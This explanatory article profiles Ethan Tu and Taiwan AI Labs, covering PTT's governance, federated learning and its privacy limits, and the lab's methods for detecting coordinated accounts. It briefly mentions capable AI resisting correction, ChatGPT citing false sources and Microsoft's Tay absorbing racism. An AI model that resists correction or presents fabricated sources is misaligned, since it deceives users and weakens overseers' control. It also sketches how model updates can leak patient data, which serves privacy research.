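# Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾) on Trustworthy AI and Disinformation Against Taiwan

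## Who is Ethan Tu, and what does he mean by trustworthy AI?

Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾) is a Taiwanese software engineer who founded PTT, Taiwan's largest online bulletin board, in 1995 and the non-profit research institute Taiwan AI Labs in 2017. In between, according to *講者介紹*, a speaker's biography from Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, he led programmers at the human genome institute of the US National Institutes of Health, then spent eleven years at Microsoft, where he directed AI research and development for the Asia-Pacific region and helped build the voice assistant Cortana. The biography also lists seats on the boards of Chunghwa Telecom and the Taiwan Creative Content Agency, and advisory posts on two government programmes for the digital economy. Since returning to Taiwan, he has argued in podcasts, on the radio and on stage that AI should be open to inspection and should learn from private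 data without collecting it, and that coordinated accounts are distorting public debate in Taiwan.

People in Taiwan listen to Tu largely because of PTT. In 2022 he said it had three to four million registered accounts and more than ten million readers, in a country of about 23 million. By then, journalists had been picking up stories from its gossip board for years. PTT users call him the "creator god" (創世神), and interviewers still introduce him that way.

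The fullest interviews with Tu are in Chinese, on 新聞真假掰, a media-literacy programme that Huang Chao-hwei (黃兆徽) hosted for the foundation behind the Taiwan FactCheck Center. The Center published written versions of all three. Huang first spoke to Tu in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and *#俄烏資訊戰 AI輔助辨識假訊息 PTT創世神杜奕瑾* is an account of that conversation. *國立教育廣播電臺【新聞真假掰】專訪杜奕瑾(台灣人工智慧實驗室創辦人)* (2022) is a full transcript of the second, which National Education Radio broadcast on 7 August 2022. *國立教育廣播電臺【新聞真假掰】ChatGPT使用者破億!「生成式AI」是什麼?* (2023) is a transcript of the third, about ChatGPT, and is dated 31 March.

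In that third interview, Huang told listeners that she had joined Taiwan AI Labs the previous September, after both 2022 interviews. In the August 2022 interview, she pressed Tu a little, asking whether PTT's moderators might become censors. She didn't challenge the lab's own claims in the same way in 2023. When Tu said that what a model learns from hospital records raises no privacy problem, she helped him explain it. The transcripts are good evidence of what Tu thinks, but Huang seldom challenges his views in them.

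### PTT and equality of voice

PTT began as a way around university rules. In the mid-1990s, Taiwanese students talked online through bulletin board systems, text-only forums that ran on a single computer. Tu and some of his classmates helped run the official one at National Taiwan University. Tu says the university sent them an official letter asking them to remove nicknames, because some users had been arranging one-night stands under them. The students thought a forum should not have to change because a teacher disapproved, so Tu, then a second-year computer science student, set up his own board on a personal computer in his dormitory (吳 and 陳, *#俄烏資訊戰 「PTT創世神」杜奕瑾談社群「協同性行為」管制措施*).

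He and his friends made the site non-profit and open source, so anyone could read, reuse and change its code. They also gave it something like a constitution. The users of each board elect a moderator, who decides which posts stay up, and they can vote that moderator out. Moderators of related boards form a group under a leader who normally knows the subject. A law student, for example, looks after the law boards. Site administrators rank above the group leaders, but their powers are divided, so those who manage the boards have no say over user accounts, and vice versa. Administrators set general rules and cannot easily bypass the group leaders to interfere in a discussion.

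Tu likened this to the separation of powers in a democracy. He was particularly worried that a large group would absorb a small one. Under this system, a small university department could keep its own board and moderator whatever a bigger department wanted. He admitted that the system had been messy for years. When he graduated in 2000, he handed PTT to younger students. He says he never thought of turning it into a company, because it grew through the work of everyone who had contributed.

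PTT does not rank posts for each reader, so everyone who opens a board sees the same thing. Tu pointed out that each user on Facebook or Twitter sees a different selection, and that outsiders have no good way to learn how the company ranks or removes content. PTT's uniformity later allowed his lab to look for coordinated accounts there.

Tu draws from all this a principle he calls equality of voice (聲量平權), which is that nobody should be able to buy or fake a louder voice in public debate. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's 2022 transcript, he denied being against business or advertising and praised Google for keeping advertisements separate from search results. He also said that someone who openly takes a sponsor's money to praise Russia and disparage Ukraine is within his rights. Tu opposes posting the same message through many accounts so that it passes for the will of the public. Since labelled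 advertising is also a bought voice, in practice he objects more to concealment than to money.

PTT's history shows why he cares about the difference. The site sold no advertising, so public relations firms that wanted influence there tried to buy accounts instead. Huang recalled that a single account had at times cost tens of thousands of Taiwan dollars. Tu described firms planting a supposed leak on the gossip board and then having friendly media report it as news.

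### Tay and the question of responsibility

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, did much to shape Tu's thinking about AI. He told Huang in 2023 that his team at Microsoft worked on two kinds of conversational software: the assistant Cortana, which had to be right, and chatbots, which kept people company in idle moments and whose mistakes seemed to matter less. Tay learned how to talk from what people wrote on Twitter, where crowds came to play with it. It also picked up hatred, prejudice and racism, which the developers had not foreseen, and they took it down within about a day.

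Tu's account of Tay focuses on the law, while others focus on the abuse. He said no one knew whether the blame for a racist remark by the chatbot lay with the people who trained the algorithm, with Microsoft, or with nobody, since a virtual character was only answering its users. The team chose to keep Tay offline until somebody had worked that out. This is one participant's memory, seven years after the event, and it makes the withdrawal sound more deliberate than a one-day rescue probably was. Tu returned to the question of responsibility in an English interview with Glenn and Sheives (2024), in *Forum Q&A*, for the US National Endowment for Democracy. He complained that platforms call their AI a black box, disclaim responsibility for what it does, and then refuse to explain it because the algorithm is a trade secret.

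### Between "Big Government" and "Big Tech"

Tu told Huang that by 2016 he expected AI to become a kind of superpower within technology, owned by either "Big Government" or "Big Tech." Governments, above all authoritarian ones, would gather data and computing power in the name of the national interest, and multinational companies would do the same for profit. He thought people's rights and privacy would suffer under either. He intended Taiwan AI Labs as a third option and compared founding it to founding PTT, because he again wanted an open, non-profit alternative in a field that commercial firms were about to fill.

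Tu's earlier account, a 2019 article for Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), was mostly about talent. Taiwanese engineers had helped to build IBM's Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, but most people of that calibre worked abroad, and he wanted to give them a reason to work on local problems. The lab's first successes were of that sort, such as a speech-to-text app that became an aid for deaf users. The article already included respect for privacy and the phrase "people-centred" (以人為本), but not the contest between states and corporations. Tu may have had that contest in mind from the start, but it is more prominent in his later accounts, after the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

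The third course has also involved commerce. Tu told Glenn and Sheives that profit can compromise the ethics codes of large companies, while his own organisations measure success by impact. A year later, 趙 (2025) reported on an industry meeting where the lab promoted FedGPT, its language model for banks, hospitals and other firms, and Tu called trustworthy technology a Taiwanese strength that would open foreign markets. By 2025, then, he was also making a case for his own product, though that does not refute his argument about Big Tech.

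### The tests for responsible AI

In 2017, Tu called his goal of trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". In the Taiwan FactCheck Center's 2023 transcript, he set two conditions for it. Developers must respect privacy and obtain their data lawfully, and outsiders must be able to check the algorithm for bias before it reaches the market. To meet the first condition, he relies on federated learning, which trains a shared model while each institution keeps its own data. To describe the second, he uses the terms transparent, traceable, explainable, verifiable and auditable.

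He did not define these terms one by one, but each has a fairly settled meaning. A model that reads chest X-rays, like the one his lab built during the pandemic, is transparent if its developers disclose how it works and what kind of data they trained it on. It is traceable if someone can follow a particular result back to the version of the model and the data that produced it. It is explainable if a doctor can find out why it flagged one lung and not another. Another hospital can verify the model by checking whether it achieves the advertised accuracy on that hospital's own patients. An audit goes further, with an independent inspector examining the code and records to establish whether the developers followed the rules.

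A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. The second hospital may confirm that the X-ray model is accurate even though nobody can explain how it reaches its results, as is usual with large neural networks. Tu tends not to separate the five, and his list varies. TaiwanPlus' *When AI Sings* quotes him as asking for AI that is "verifiable, traceable, and auditable before you use it". The piece is an AI-generated summary of a 2025 English interview, and the broadcaster's fact checkers verified the summary. That version of the list omits explanation, the hardest of the five for a language model.

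### Why a polite chatbot worried him

Huang interviewed Tu about ChatGPT in early 2023, after it had gained 100 million users in two months. Tu thought it was a great advance on Tay. Its makers had trained it to give long, reasoned and polite answers, and to hold back when a reply might be illegal or immoral. But Tu said it had learned those restraints from examples too, and where it had learned none, it said whatever seemed plausible. When he tested it, it cited sources for things that were untrue. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【瑞薩紀錄片到華山】杜奕瑾談假訊息* (2023) covers a Taipei forum on 24 March 2023, where Tu said that ChatGPT talks nonsense with a straight face and isn't meant for checking facts.

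Tu granted that the training makes answers more accurate overall, but he worried that it also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. A false or biased answer that gets through has already satisfied the rules meant to stop it, so it looks like a good answer. *ChatGPT恐成最大假訊息製造源?*, 張 and 張's write-up of the interview, centres on this concern. Tay's failures were obvious, whereas a courteous reply with references gives the reader little reason to check it.

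The argument holds for plausible errors of any kind, including human ones, but Tu had little evidence for it. He relied on his own trials and offered no measurements, and the version of ChatGPT he tried in early 2023 has since been replaced.

By 2025 he was proposing a remedy. At the meeting that 趙 covered, he said companies need a GPT that has professional training and is careful in what it says, not one that knows everything. But his own reasoning from 2023 implies that a careful manner is little proof that a model is trustworthy. The lab's other selling point, that FedGPT is supposed to base its answers on a company's internal documents, is stronger because staff can check the answers against those documents.

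### The risks he stresses, and the one he leaves out

In nearly every interview about AI, Tu discusses error, bias and the concentration of ownership that led him to found the lab, but he spends more time on manipulation than on any of these. He told Huang that a language model can phrase one message in a hundred different ways, so tools that count repeated words no longer reveal a campaign. He did not expect detectors to solve the problem either, because an attacker can use a detector to train the next generator to evade it. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's account of the first 2022 interview, he also called it very dangerous to let AI decide whether news is true.

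He also worries about people losing control of their own likeness. A voice actor who had worked with the lab heard a copy of his voice saying things he had never said, withdrew from the research and asked the lab to destroy the data. A presenter at *CommonWealth Magazine* (天下雜誌), however, found it convenient to have a synthetic version of her voice read out articles. Tu thought the two reacted differently because she could control how her voice was used.

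In these interviews, Tu says almost nothing about loss of control in the larger sense, the possibility that capable AI systems might act against people's wishes and resist correction. He comes closest in a 2025 remark to TaiwanPlus that "humans will be the boss of AI". He was talking about whether AI would replace people, and he said it would not because of human creativity and investigative skill. Speakers at the lab's industry meeting that year even listed self-improvement among the coming trends in AI, as something businesses would want.

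His 2023 interview clarifies what being the boss would involve. He predicted that AI would take the front line in customer service and people would move to a second line, where they would teach it, check its answers and correct them. That arrangement depends on people being able to recognise wrong answers, and Tu had explained earlier in the interview why that was getting harder.

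## How can AI learn from private data without collecting it?

When Tu returned to Taiwan, people in medical AI were arguing about whether hospital data should go to the state or to a company such as Google. He proposed leaving the data in the hospitals. In a 2023 interview with Taiwan FactCheck Center, he explained the idea with an analogy from a conversation with Yang Pan-chyr (楊泮池), a former president of National Taiwan University. A doctor can work in many hospitals and learn from different patients and equipment, so training the best doctor doesn't require sending every patient to one hospital. Tu's plan similarly sends the algorithm to the hospitals, which agree beforehand to store their records in a common format so that one program can run in all of them.

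### How the model travels

Federated learning lets AI learn from private data without collecting it. McMahan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2016, according to the review *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications*. A Taiwanese study of COVID-19 deaths, *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities*, followed the usual steps with hospitals in Taipei, Hsinchu and Yunlin. Each hospital received the same starting model and trained it on its own patients' data. It then sent the changes in the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, to a central server. The server combined the changes and sent the improved model back, and the cycle repeated.

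The standard way to combine the results is an average in which larger hospitals count for more. If three hospitals have n₁, n₂ and n₃ records, and training leaves them with the values w₁, w₂ and w₃ for a particular weight, the new shared value is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Suppose the hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 X-rays, and the weight starts at 0.50. Local training changes it to 0.60 at the first hospital, 0.40 at the second and 0.90 at the third. The new value is (3,600 + 1,200 + 900) / 10,000, or 0.57. The server repeats this for every weight in the model, which may have millions.

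In this example, the smallest hospital's data produced the largest change, but averaging removed most of it. If that hospital's patients are unusual, the shared model may work poorly for them, even though the reason for using many hospitals was to include varied patients. There is also some loss compared with pooling the data, because hospitals usually take many training steps between reports to save communication, and their copies of the model drift apart in the meantime. If every hospital took a single step on all its records before reporting, the average would match what one central computer would have calculated.

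### Federated validation

Tu pairs federated learning with federated validation, in which several hospitals each test a finished model on their own patient records and report the scores without sharing the records. His lab, Taiwan AI Labs, has published *FLaVor*, software for both.

Validation matters because models often do worse outside the hospital that trained them. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Accelerating the Commercialization of Smart Healthcare Products in Taiwan* attributes this to small training sets, often a few hundred to several thousand samples. The ministry has set up a centre for external validation. Taipei Times (2025) reported an agreement between the ministry and Mahidol University in Thailand that lets developers in either country pay to have their models tested in both, with support from the ministry's federated platform.

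Averaging the hospitals' scores can give the wrong overall result. Say one hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and the model finds 90 of those. A second hospital has 1,000 patients, but only 10 are ill, and the model finds 5. Averaging the two detection rates by number of patients gives 70%, but the model actually found 95 of 110 cases, or 86%. The hospitals can avoid this error by reporting counts instead of percentages.

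### The hospital alliance and its models

Tu's lab launched the Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance in January 2021, with Tu as president, to bring together hospitals, companies and universities. The government portal AI Taiwan published the announcement as *“Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance” encourages AI advancement while protecting privacy rights*. In 2023 Tu said the lab worked with about 80% of Taiwan's medical centres, the top tier of its hospitals, and that around 120 teams were working on medical images and genomes. He later put the share at 92% in *How AI is Shaping Taiwan's Security, Society, and Strategy*, an episode of the German Marshall Fund podcast Taiwan Frontlines.

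Taipei Medical University's *Taiwan Smart Healthcare Alliance (Tsha) Organizes Project-Based Research Consortia* counts 19 medical centres in the country. Fifteen of them would be 79%, which fits the first figure. No whole number out of 19 gives 92%, so Tu must have used a different base or measured something else. He also said in a March 2025 speech, covered in UDN's *打造可信任的聯邦式AI平台 讓智慧醫療從高雄走向世界* (2025), that the alliance had created 161 models across hospitals. That total doesn't show how many of the models regulators have approved or how many help doctors every day.

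Tu's usual example is the chest X-ray model for COVID-19, which he says the lab trained on images held in separate hospitals. An early report in Med-Tech News said the model was 89% accurate in spotting signs of the disease two to five days before official diagnosis, and that four medical centres had adopted it. Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration approved the system as a special case on 27 May 2021. A doctor at National Taiwan University Hospital then put its accuracy in clinical trials at 80%, according to AI Taiwan's *CORONAVIRUS/Taiwan approves AI-based detection system for COVID-19* (2021). Tu owned Taiwan Medical Imaging, the company that brought the system to market.

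Neither percentage is very informative by itself. If one patient in a hundred has COVID-19, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate. A hospital therefore needs to know separately how many infections the system misses and how many false alarms it raises.

Much better figures exist for DeepMets, which outlines brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere. The lab developed it with Taipei Veterans General Hospital, and Taiwan approved it in September 2022, according to APAC CIOOutlook. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in May 2025, and its summary (FDA, 2025) describes a test on scans from 158 American patients at 16 imaging facilities. DeepMets found 90% of the 289 tumours that were at least 10 mm across, with about one false detection for every three patients. It did worse on patients with more than 15 tumours, finding 80% and making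 three false detections for every four patients. The software draws a first outline for radiotherapy, which a doctor has to check, and it is used on patients whose metastases doctors have already found, not to diagnose cancer.

This is good evidence that a Taiwanese model can work on foreign patients, but poor evidence for federated learning. According to the FDA summary, the developers trained DeepMets on 1,029 patients from one medical centre, then tuned it on 559 from a nationwide database. The summary doesn't mention federated learning, and a nationwide database sounds more like the pooling that Tu wants to avoid. University of the Philippines Manila reported a different account from a radiologist at the Taipei hospital, who said six hospitals had contributed the initial data. Even if both accounts are partly right, several hospitals can contribute data without using federated learning.

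Tu often adds that his lab was first in the world. He told Huang that the X-ray model was the world's first to win emergency authorisation from Taiwan's regulator, which only means that it was the first in Taiwan. DeepMets was not the first of its kind in the United States, where Vysioneer (2021) had announced clearance of its own tumour-outlining software four years earlier. The FDA cleared DeepMets as substantially equivalent to that product. (Tu's own claim for DeepMets was narrower, that it was the first such model to pass in Taiwan.)

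He has also called the 2021 alliance the world's first for federated learning, but hospitals elsewhere were already working this way. *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) described collaboration between medical institutions without sharing patient data, and *The future of digital health with federated learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) set out the wider prospects. Taiwan may have been first with a formal national alliance, depending on what counts as one. In 2025 Tu called a newer group of four medical centres in Kaohsiung the world's first federated alliance for smart medicine.

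### Contact tracing on the phone

During the pandemic, the lab applied the same principle to a contact-tracing app and made its code open source in April 2020. Phones that came near each other exchanged anonymous Bluetooth codes, and each phone kept its own record of contacts for 14 days. Tu argued that this left no central database for a hacker to steal or an official to search. In such systems, a person who tests positive releases their codes, and other phones check them against their own records.

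The app is perhaps the purest example of what Tu wants, because each user holds the only copy of their data. It isn't federated learning, since it trains no model. Tu called this app a world first too, but Apple and Google announced a similar joint system on 10 April 2020, so the lab was ahead by days at most.

### Do the weights give anything away?

Tu told Huang that the model weights that leave a hospital raise no privacy problem. He added that hospitals anonymise the data first and that the data never leave the building. Similarly, *Federated Learning for Healthcare Informatics* (2019) said that keeping data local "effectively protects the patient privacy". Both claims are wrong if taken as absolute, because weights can still reveal some private information, though far less than a copy of the records would.

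Suppose a very small model predicts a patient's risk by multiplying their age by a weight and adding a constant. When it trains on one patient, the constant changes in proportion to the error, and the weight changes in proportion to the error times the age. If the constant changes by 0.002 and the weight by 0.14, anyone who sees both changes can divide 0.14 by 0.002 and learn that the patient is 70.

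Real updates mix many patients and many training steps, so simple division no longer works. An attacker can still guess at an image, calculate the update it would have produced, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. This gets harder as the number of patients grows. The finished model can also leak information. For instance, its predictions can be noticeably more confident for patients it trained on, which may reveal that someone attended a particular clinic. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wrote in *Protecting trained models in privacy-preserving federated learning* (2024) that trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text, and the US standards agency NIST published the same warning. Removing names beforehand helps only partly, because a scan or a clinical note can identify someone without a name.

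Tu's analogy has the same gap. Doctors who move between hospitals remember some of their patients, which is one reason they have a duty of confidentiality.

One protection, secure aggregation, hides each hospital's update from the server. Say two hospitals want to report changes of 0.10 and 0.30, and privately agree on a random number, 7. The first adds it and sends 7.10, and the second subtracts it and sends −6.70. Neither true value can be worked out from what the server receives, but the total is still 0.40. With more hospitals, each pair agrees on its own random number.

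Secure aggregation requires extra computing and communication, though the burden can be manageable. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes an encrypted genetic analysis of 401,000 people that took less than five hours. That analysis was a statistical regression, and large neural networks require more resources. But even with secure aggregation, a dishonest server can still extract users' data by altering the model it sends out, according to work by Zhao and colleagues cited in *Federated Learning in Genetics* (2024). Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the finished model from retaining details of its training data.

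For that, developers can use differential privacy. They limit how far any one person's record can move the model and then add random noise. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S. A training method M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε limits how much one person's data can affect the result. Ignoring δ, an ε of 0.1 means that including a patient's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor rises to about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is a very weak guarantee.

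A smaller ε requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. Accuracy is likely to fall most for patients with rare diseases, because the model has few examples of their condition to learn from and the method deliberately blurs individual cases. The loss varies with the task, so researchers have to measure it. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) presents a platform for measuring it with brain scans. Working systems tend to combine several protections. The framework in *Experiences Building Enterprise-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning to Power AI for Science* (2025) uses federated learning, differential privacy and confidential computing, which shields data inside the processor while it works on them. In Taiwan, a team at National Sun Yat-sen University has developed its own privacy protection for hospital AI, according to *How Hospitals Can Use AI Without Exposing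 Patient Data* (2026).

Tu's engineers evidently knew that a model's weights can reveal information about its training data, because the first release of *Harmonia*, Taiwan AI Labs' open-source system, included modules for differential privacy. It is unclear whether the lab uses them on patient data. The FDA's summary of DeepMets reports no such protection, and Tu mentioned only anonymisation and local storage to Huang. A hospital deciding whether to join would want to know whether the lab adds noise to its model and, if so, what ε it uses.

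### Secondary use and the right to be forgotten

Tu's other reason for leaving data in place is the risk of secondary use, meaning use for something other than the original purpose. Once a hospital hands over its records, it can't know what the recipient will do with them. He compared this to Facebook, whose users joined to make friends and then found that the company was using their data to sell advertising. Under a federated system, he said, the owner of the data can decide whether to join each new project.

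He defends the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, on the same grounds. He sees its purpose as giving people back their data, and considers it a prejudice that Taiwanese media often call the law the strictest in the world. The right to erasure lets people tell a platform to delete their data, and the right to portability lets them download it and take it to a competitor, so a platform can't lock users in by keeping their data. At the 2025 industry meeting that 趙 covered, Tu added that clear rules are better for companies than vague ones, and that firms gain by complying early.

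This is data sovereignty in the personal sense, meaning control by the people the data is about. Federated learning gives them less control than Tu suggests, because the "owner" who decides whether to join is normally the hospital. A patient who had a scan for treatment may never learn that it also trained a commercial product. Although federated learning prevents the scan from being copied, this is still secondary use, and preventing it requires consent or law.

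Erasure is also harder than Tu makes it sound. He told Huang that a platform must delete every record whenever the user asks, but the GDPR makes exceptions, including some for public health and research. If a patient withdraws, the hospital can delete the scan, but the shared model keeps what it learned from that scan. Developers may have to retrain the model to remove that influence. Tu's support for a right to be forgotten is therefore hard to reconcile with his view that weights are no concern.

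### From the patient to the country

Tu argues that, just as hospitals shouldn't have to send their records to Google, Taiwan shouldn't have to depend on foreign companies for its AI. Officials have begun to make similar arguments. When the health ministry announced an international centre for federated learning in January, the minister cited both sovereignty and privacy, according to Taipei Times (2026).

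Asked on Taiwan Frontlines how Taiwan could depend less on foreign models, Tu proposed that Taiwanese organisations train their own to work alongside ChatGPT or Gemini. He described three language models for this purpose. TAIDE is a public project under the National Science and Technology Council, in which students learn to build models and tune them with Taiwanese data. TAME, short for Taiwan Multiple Expert AI Model, is open source, and companies can adapt it for fields such as health care or banking. Federated GPT, or FedGPT, is a closed model that Tu's lab trains partly on licensed data. Customers pay a fee to use it and tune it further.

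The first TAIDE models released to the public, in 2024, were only partly "locally trained". They were adaptations of Meta's Llama, so Taiwan controlled the tuning and the local data but not the underlying model. Tu said on the podcast that the United States still leads in general-purpose models and that Taiwan's strength is in smaller ones for particular fields. The lab's best evidence for this was a test of financial knowledge in traditional Chinese, reported by 趙, in which a 34-billion-parameter version of FedGPT beat a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. That was in early 2025, and newer models have since overtaken those FedGPT was tested against.

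FedGPT runs inside the customer's own data centre, which keeps confidential documents away from outside providers. It counts as federated learning only when several customers combine what their copies have learned, as a group of banks did to train a shared model for detecting fraud. The question about weights then applies to bank customers as it did to patients.

Tu compares the lab to a university that trains a model and then sends it to work for a company. But the company can't examine all the model's training data, because using licensed data makes FedGPT lawful but is also a reason to keep it closed. TAME is easier for outsiders to inspect, and in that respect it is closer to the open AI that Tu set out to build.

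## How does his lab detect coordinated accounts, and what has it found?

Tu thinks it is dangerous to let AI decide whether news is true, so his lab studies how accounts behave. It looks for coordinated behaviour (協同性行為), in which accounts repeatedly appear together, fall silent together and push the same message. A hundred linked accounts promoting a story fit this description even if the story is true, while one person posting a false story does not.

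Taiwanese internet users often accuse a suspicious commenter of belonging to a "cyber army" (網軍) or of being "fifty-cent" (五毛), which means taking small payments from Beijing. Tu avoids both terms. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's August 2022 transcript, he objected that a single account is not an army. He also said that "fifty-cent" implies payment in Chinese currency, which his lab, not being the National Security Bureau, had no means of proving. He added that people whose opinions match Beijing's aren't necessarily working for it. The lab has been less careful in its English reports, which call the accounts "trolls".

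### Measuring how often two accounts appear together

On PTT, where every reader sees the same posts, the lab uses the phi coefficient. This is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly two yes-or-no events go together, in this case two accounts joining a discussion. Let a be the number of discussions that both accounts joined, b the number that only the first joined, c the number that only the second joined, and d the number that neither joined. Then

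φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The formula works for anything that can occur in pairs. For example, *Ethnobotanical survey of herbal medicines for anti-COVID-19 used by traditional Chinese medicine* applies it to herbs that pharmacies combine in a prescription.

Suppose PTT has 1,000 discussions, and two accounts each join 50 of them. If they choose independently, they will share about 2.5 discussions on average. If they share 19, then a is 19, b and c are 31 each, and d is 919. The top of the fraction is 16,500 and the bottom is 47,500, so φ is about 0.35. If they had shared three or four discussions, φ would have been about 0.02.

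In 2022, Tu told Huang that ordinary users scored about 0.02 with one another and that the lab was tracking accounts at 0.35.

### Two groups on PTT

The lab had found several hundred such accounts, out of more than three million on the site. The two largest groups had nearly 100 accounts each, and both posted about the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's deputy prime minister had asked the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS to stop supplying Russia, and accounts in the first group repeatedly called this "emotional blackmail". They also wrote that the United States was directing events behind the scenes and that China opposed the war. Accounts in the second group blamed a German and NATO plot, and called Ukraine's president a giant baby who depended on other countries.

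Both groups seemed to follow work schedules. The first was active from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., Monday to Thursday, and the second from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on Wednesdays and Thursdays. Tu thought public relations firms were rotating several sets of accounts to avoid detection. He got this impression from people who had dealt with such firms.

Both groups also overlapped with a list of accounts the lab published in November 2021 after studying false stories about the pandemic. 吳 and 陳 describe the accounts in the two studies as nearly the same. Tu said similar accounts had also been active on the 2021 referendums, and that some groups seemed to be promoting entertainment shows.

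According to Tu, each post about "emotional blackmail" drew about five times as many users into the discussion, enough to crowd out other subjects on the gossip board. The posts may not have caused all that activity, because people who want an audience choose threads that are already busy. To measure the effect, the lab would have to compare similar threads with and without the coordinated accounts.

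### How strong is the evidence?

Tu told Huang that the chance of two accounts scoring 0.35 was 1.9 in a million, which is about one in 526,000. He called this lower than the chance of a lightning strike, but it is higher than the odds he gave for lightning, which were between one in 700,000 and one in a million.

His method for calculating the figure is a bigger problem than the slip. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, but a few people on any forum comment on almost everything, and they produce more high scores than a bell curve predicts. The lab also compares a huge number of pairs. Ten thousand active accounts form about 50 million pairs, so even at Tu's odds, about 95 would pass the threshold by chance. Chance matches would be scattered across the site, though, so they are a poor explanation for a cluster of nearly 100 accounts.

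Shared interests are a much better innocent explanation for a high φ. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 discussions are about the war, and two strangers who read only those each join 50 at random. They will share about 25, which gives a φ of 0.47, well above the lab's threshold. Tu didn't describe any correction for this.

Researchers elsewhere have tried to reduce the problem. *X under Musk's leadership*, a study of inauthentic activity on the platform, compares accounts by what they repost and gives less weight to posts that many people share. It treats the most similar 0.1% as coordinated. Two devoted followers of an obscure subject would still look suspicious, and a fixed percentage will always flag some accounts, even on a platform with no manipulation.

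At the 2023 forum that Taiwan FactCheck Center covered, Tu said that coordinated accounts had posted from 9:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. during the pandemic and were busiest at 2 p.m., when health officials held their press conference. These hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because accounts that join the same discussions are bound to be online at similar times. Many ordinary people also read PTT at work, and anyone following the outbreak had a reason to comment at 2 p.m.

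Even when posting during office hours does indicate organised activity, it doesn't show where the posters work. Hioe (2022) reported accusations that Taipei city employees had written 1,528 messages on PTT in six months, attacking social movement activists. City councillors wanted to know whether the accounts had also been used to promote the mayor, Ko Wen-je, and his party.

Several pieces of evidence still support the lab's conclusion. The accounts repeated the same wording, and many had appeared in the earlier study on a different subject. Their promotion of entertainment shows also suggests hired publicity, since people who merely share a political opinion have little reason to promote a programme together. Wang Ming-hung (王銘宏), a computer scientist at National Chung Cheng University, separately monitored PTT for at least a year. He told Taiwan FactCheck Center that he had found several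 accounts that were extremely active on weekdays and silent at weekends.

At least part of the two groups therefore probably posted in an organised way, but a high score isn't enough to call any particular account fake. PTT's administrators can help, since they can see login records. *Understanding Malicious Accounts in Online Political Discussions*, an independent study of PTT, starts from a list of malicious accounts that the site announced. The lab could check how many of its suspects appear on such lists.

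### Infodemic and the later counts

The lab now does this work through Infodemic, a platform that monitors news and social media for inauthentic accounts and the stories they spread. It covers Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok and Taiwanese sites. The Washington Times (2024) described it as a tool for people without technical training. The software groups news into events, finds clusters of accounts commenting on them, and uses language models to summarise what each cluster writes. Tu told Taiwan Frontlines that once the lab has separated real users from inauthentic ones, it can see which stories make the real users, whom he calls the victims, angry or afraid.

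Tu's figures for the scale of the problem vary widely. At the 2023 forum, he said that 10% of users were coordinated in the online attack on Ukraine before the invasion. He also said that when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, only one online message in four came from a real account. The lab had counted 18,814 posts from 2,581 coordinated accounts. If those posts were three quarters of the total, real accounts wrote only about 6,300, far too few for one of the biggest news events in Taiwan that year. Tu must have meant a much narrower set of messages than "online" suggests, but he didn't specify which.

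The lab gave proper totals in its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024), which covers the week from 30 December 2023. It identified 3,495 troll accounts, which wrote 41,733 of 2,232,393 comments, or 1.87%. They wrote almost 21% of comments on the Facebook page of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, and 7% on that of Lai Ching-te, the candidate of her Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The share was below 3% for his two rivals. These figures are more believable than those from the Pelosi visit, and more useful, because they show where the accounts might make a difference.

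Some of the groups in the report are unconvincing, however. One TikTok group consists of three accounts that were mostly active around noon on weekdays and kept writing "Go, Uncle!" "Uncle" is a nickname for Ko, who was by then running for president, and three unconnected fans posting on their lunch breaks would look much the same. The lab's English version confuses the nickname with that of Chen Shui-bian, a former president.

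The lab has better evidence of coordination behind a batch of YouTube videos called "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen". The videos, which the political scientist Austin Wang had spotted, were probably made with AI. Most of the accounts that uploaded them were created between 5 and 8 January and had posted nothing else, which shared interests can't easily explain.

Video had become a large part of the lab's work by then. Tu told a panel at Columbia University that troll accounts were using short deepfake videos with different voices and backgrounds but the same message, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI needed to combat disinformation as it moves to video*. The lab transcribed the speech and grouped the videos by story.

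### Who is behind the accounts?

On the same panel, the moderator asked Tu whether China could be identified as the source. He said it could, because the accounts echoed Chinese state media and many of them stressed China's military strength. He had been much more cautious in 2022, when he said that agreeing with Beijing was no proof of working for it.

In December 2023 the lab reported that troll groups had changed themes at the same time as outlets such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, according to Taipei Times (2023). A shared change of subject is stronger evidence of coordination than a shared opinion, though it can also happen when both sides are reacting to the same news.

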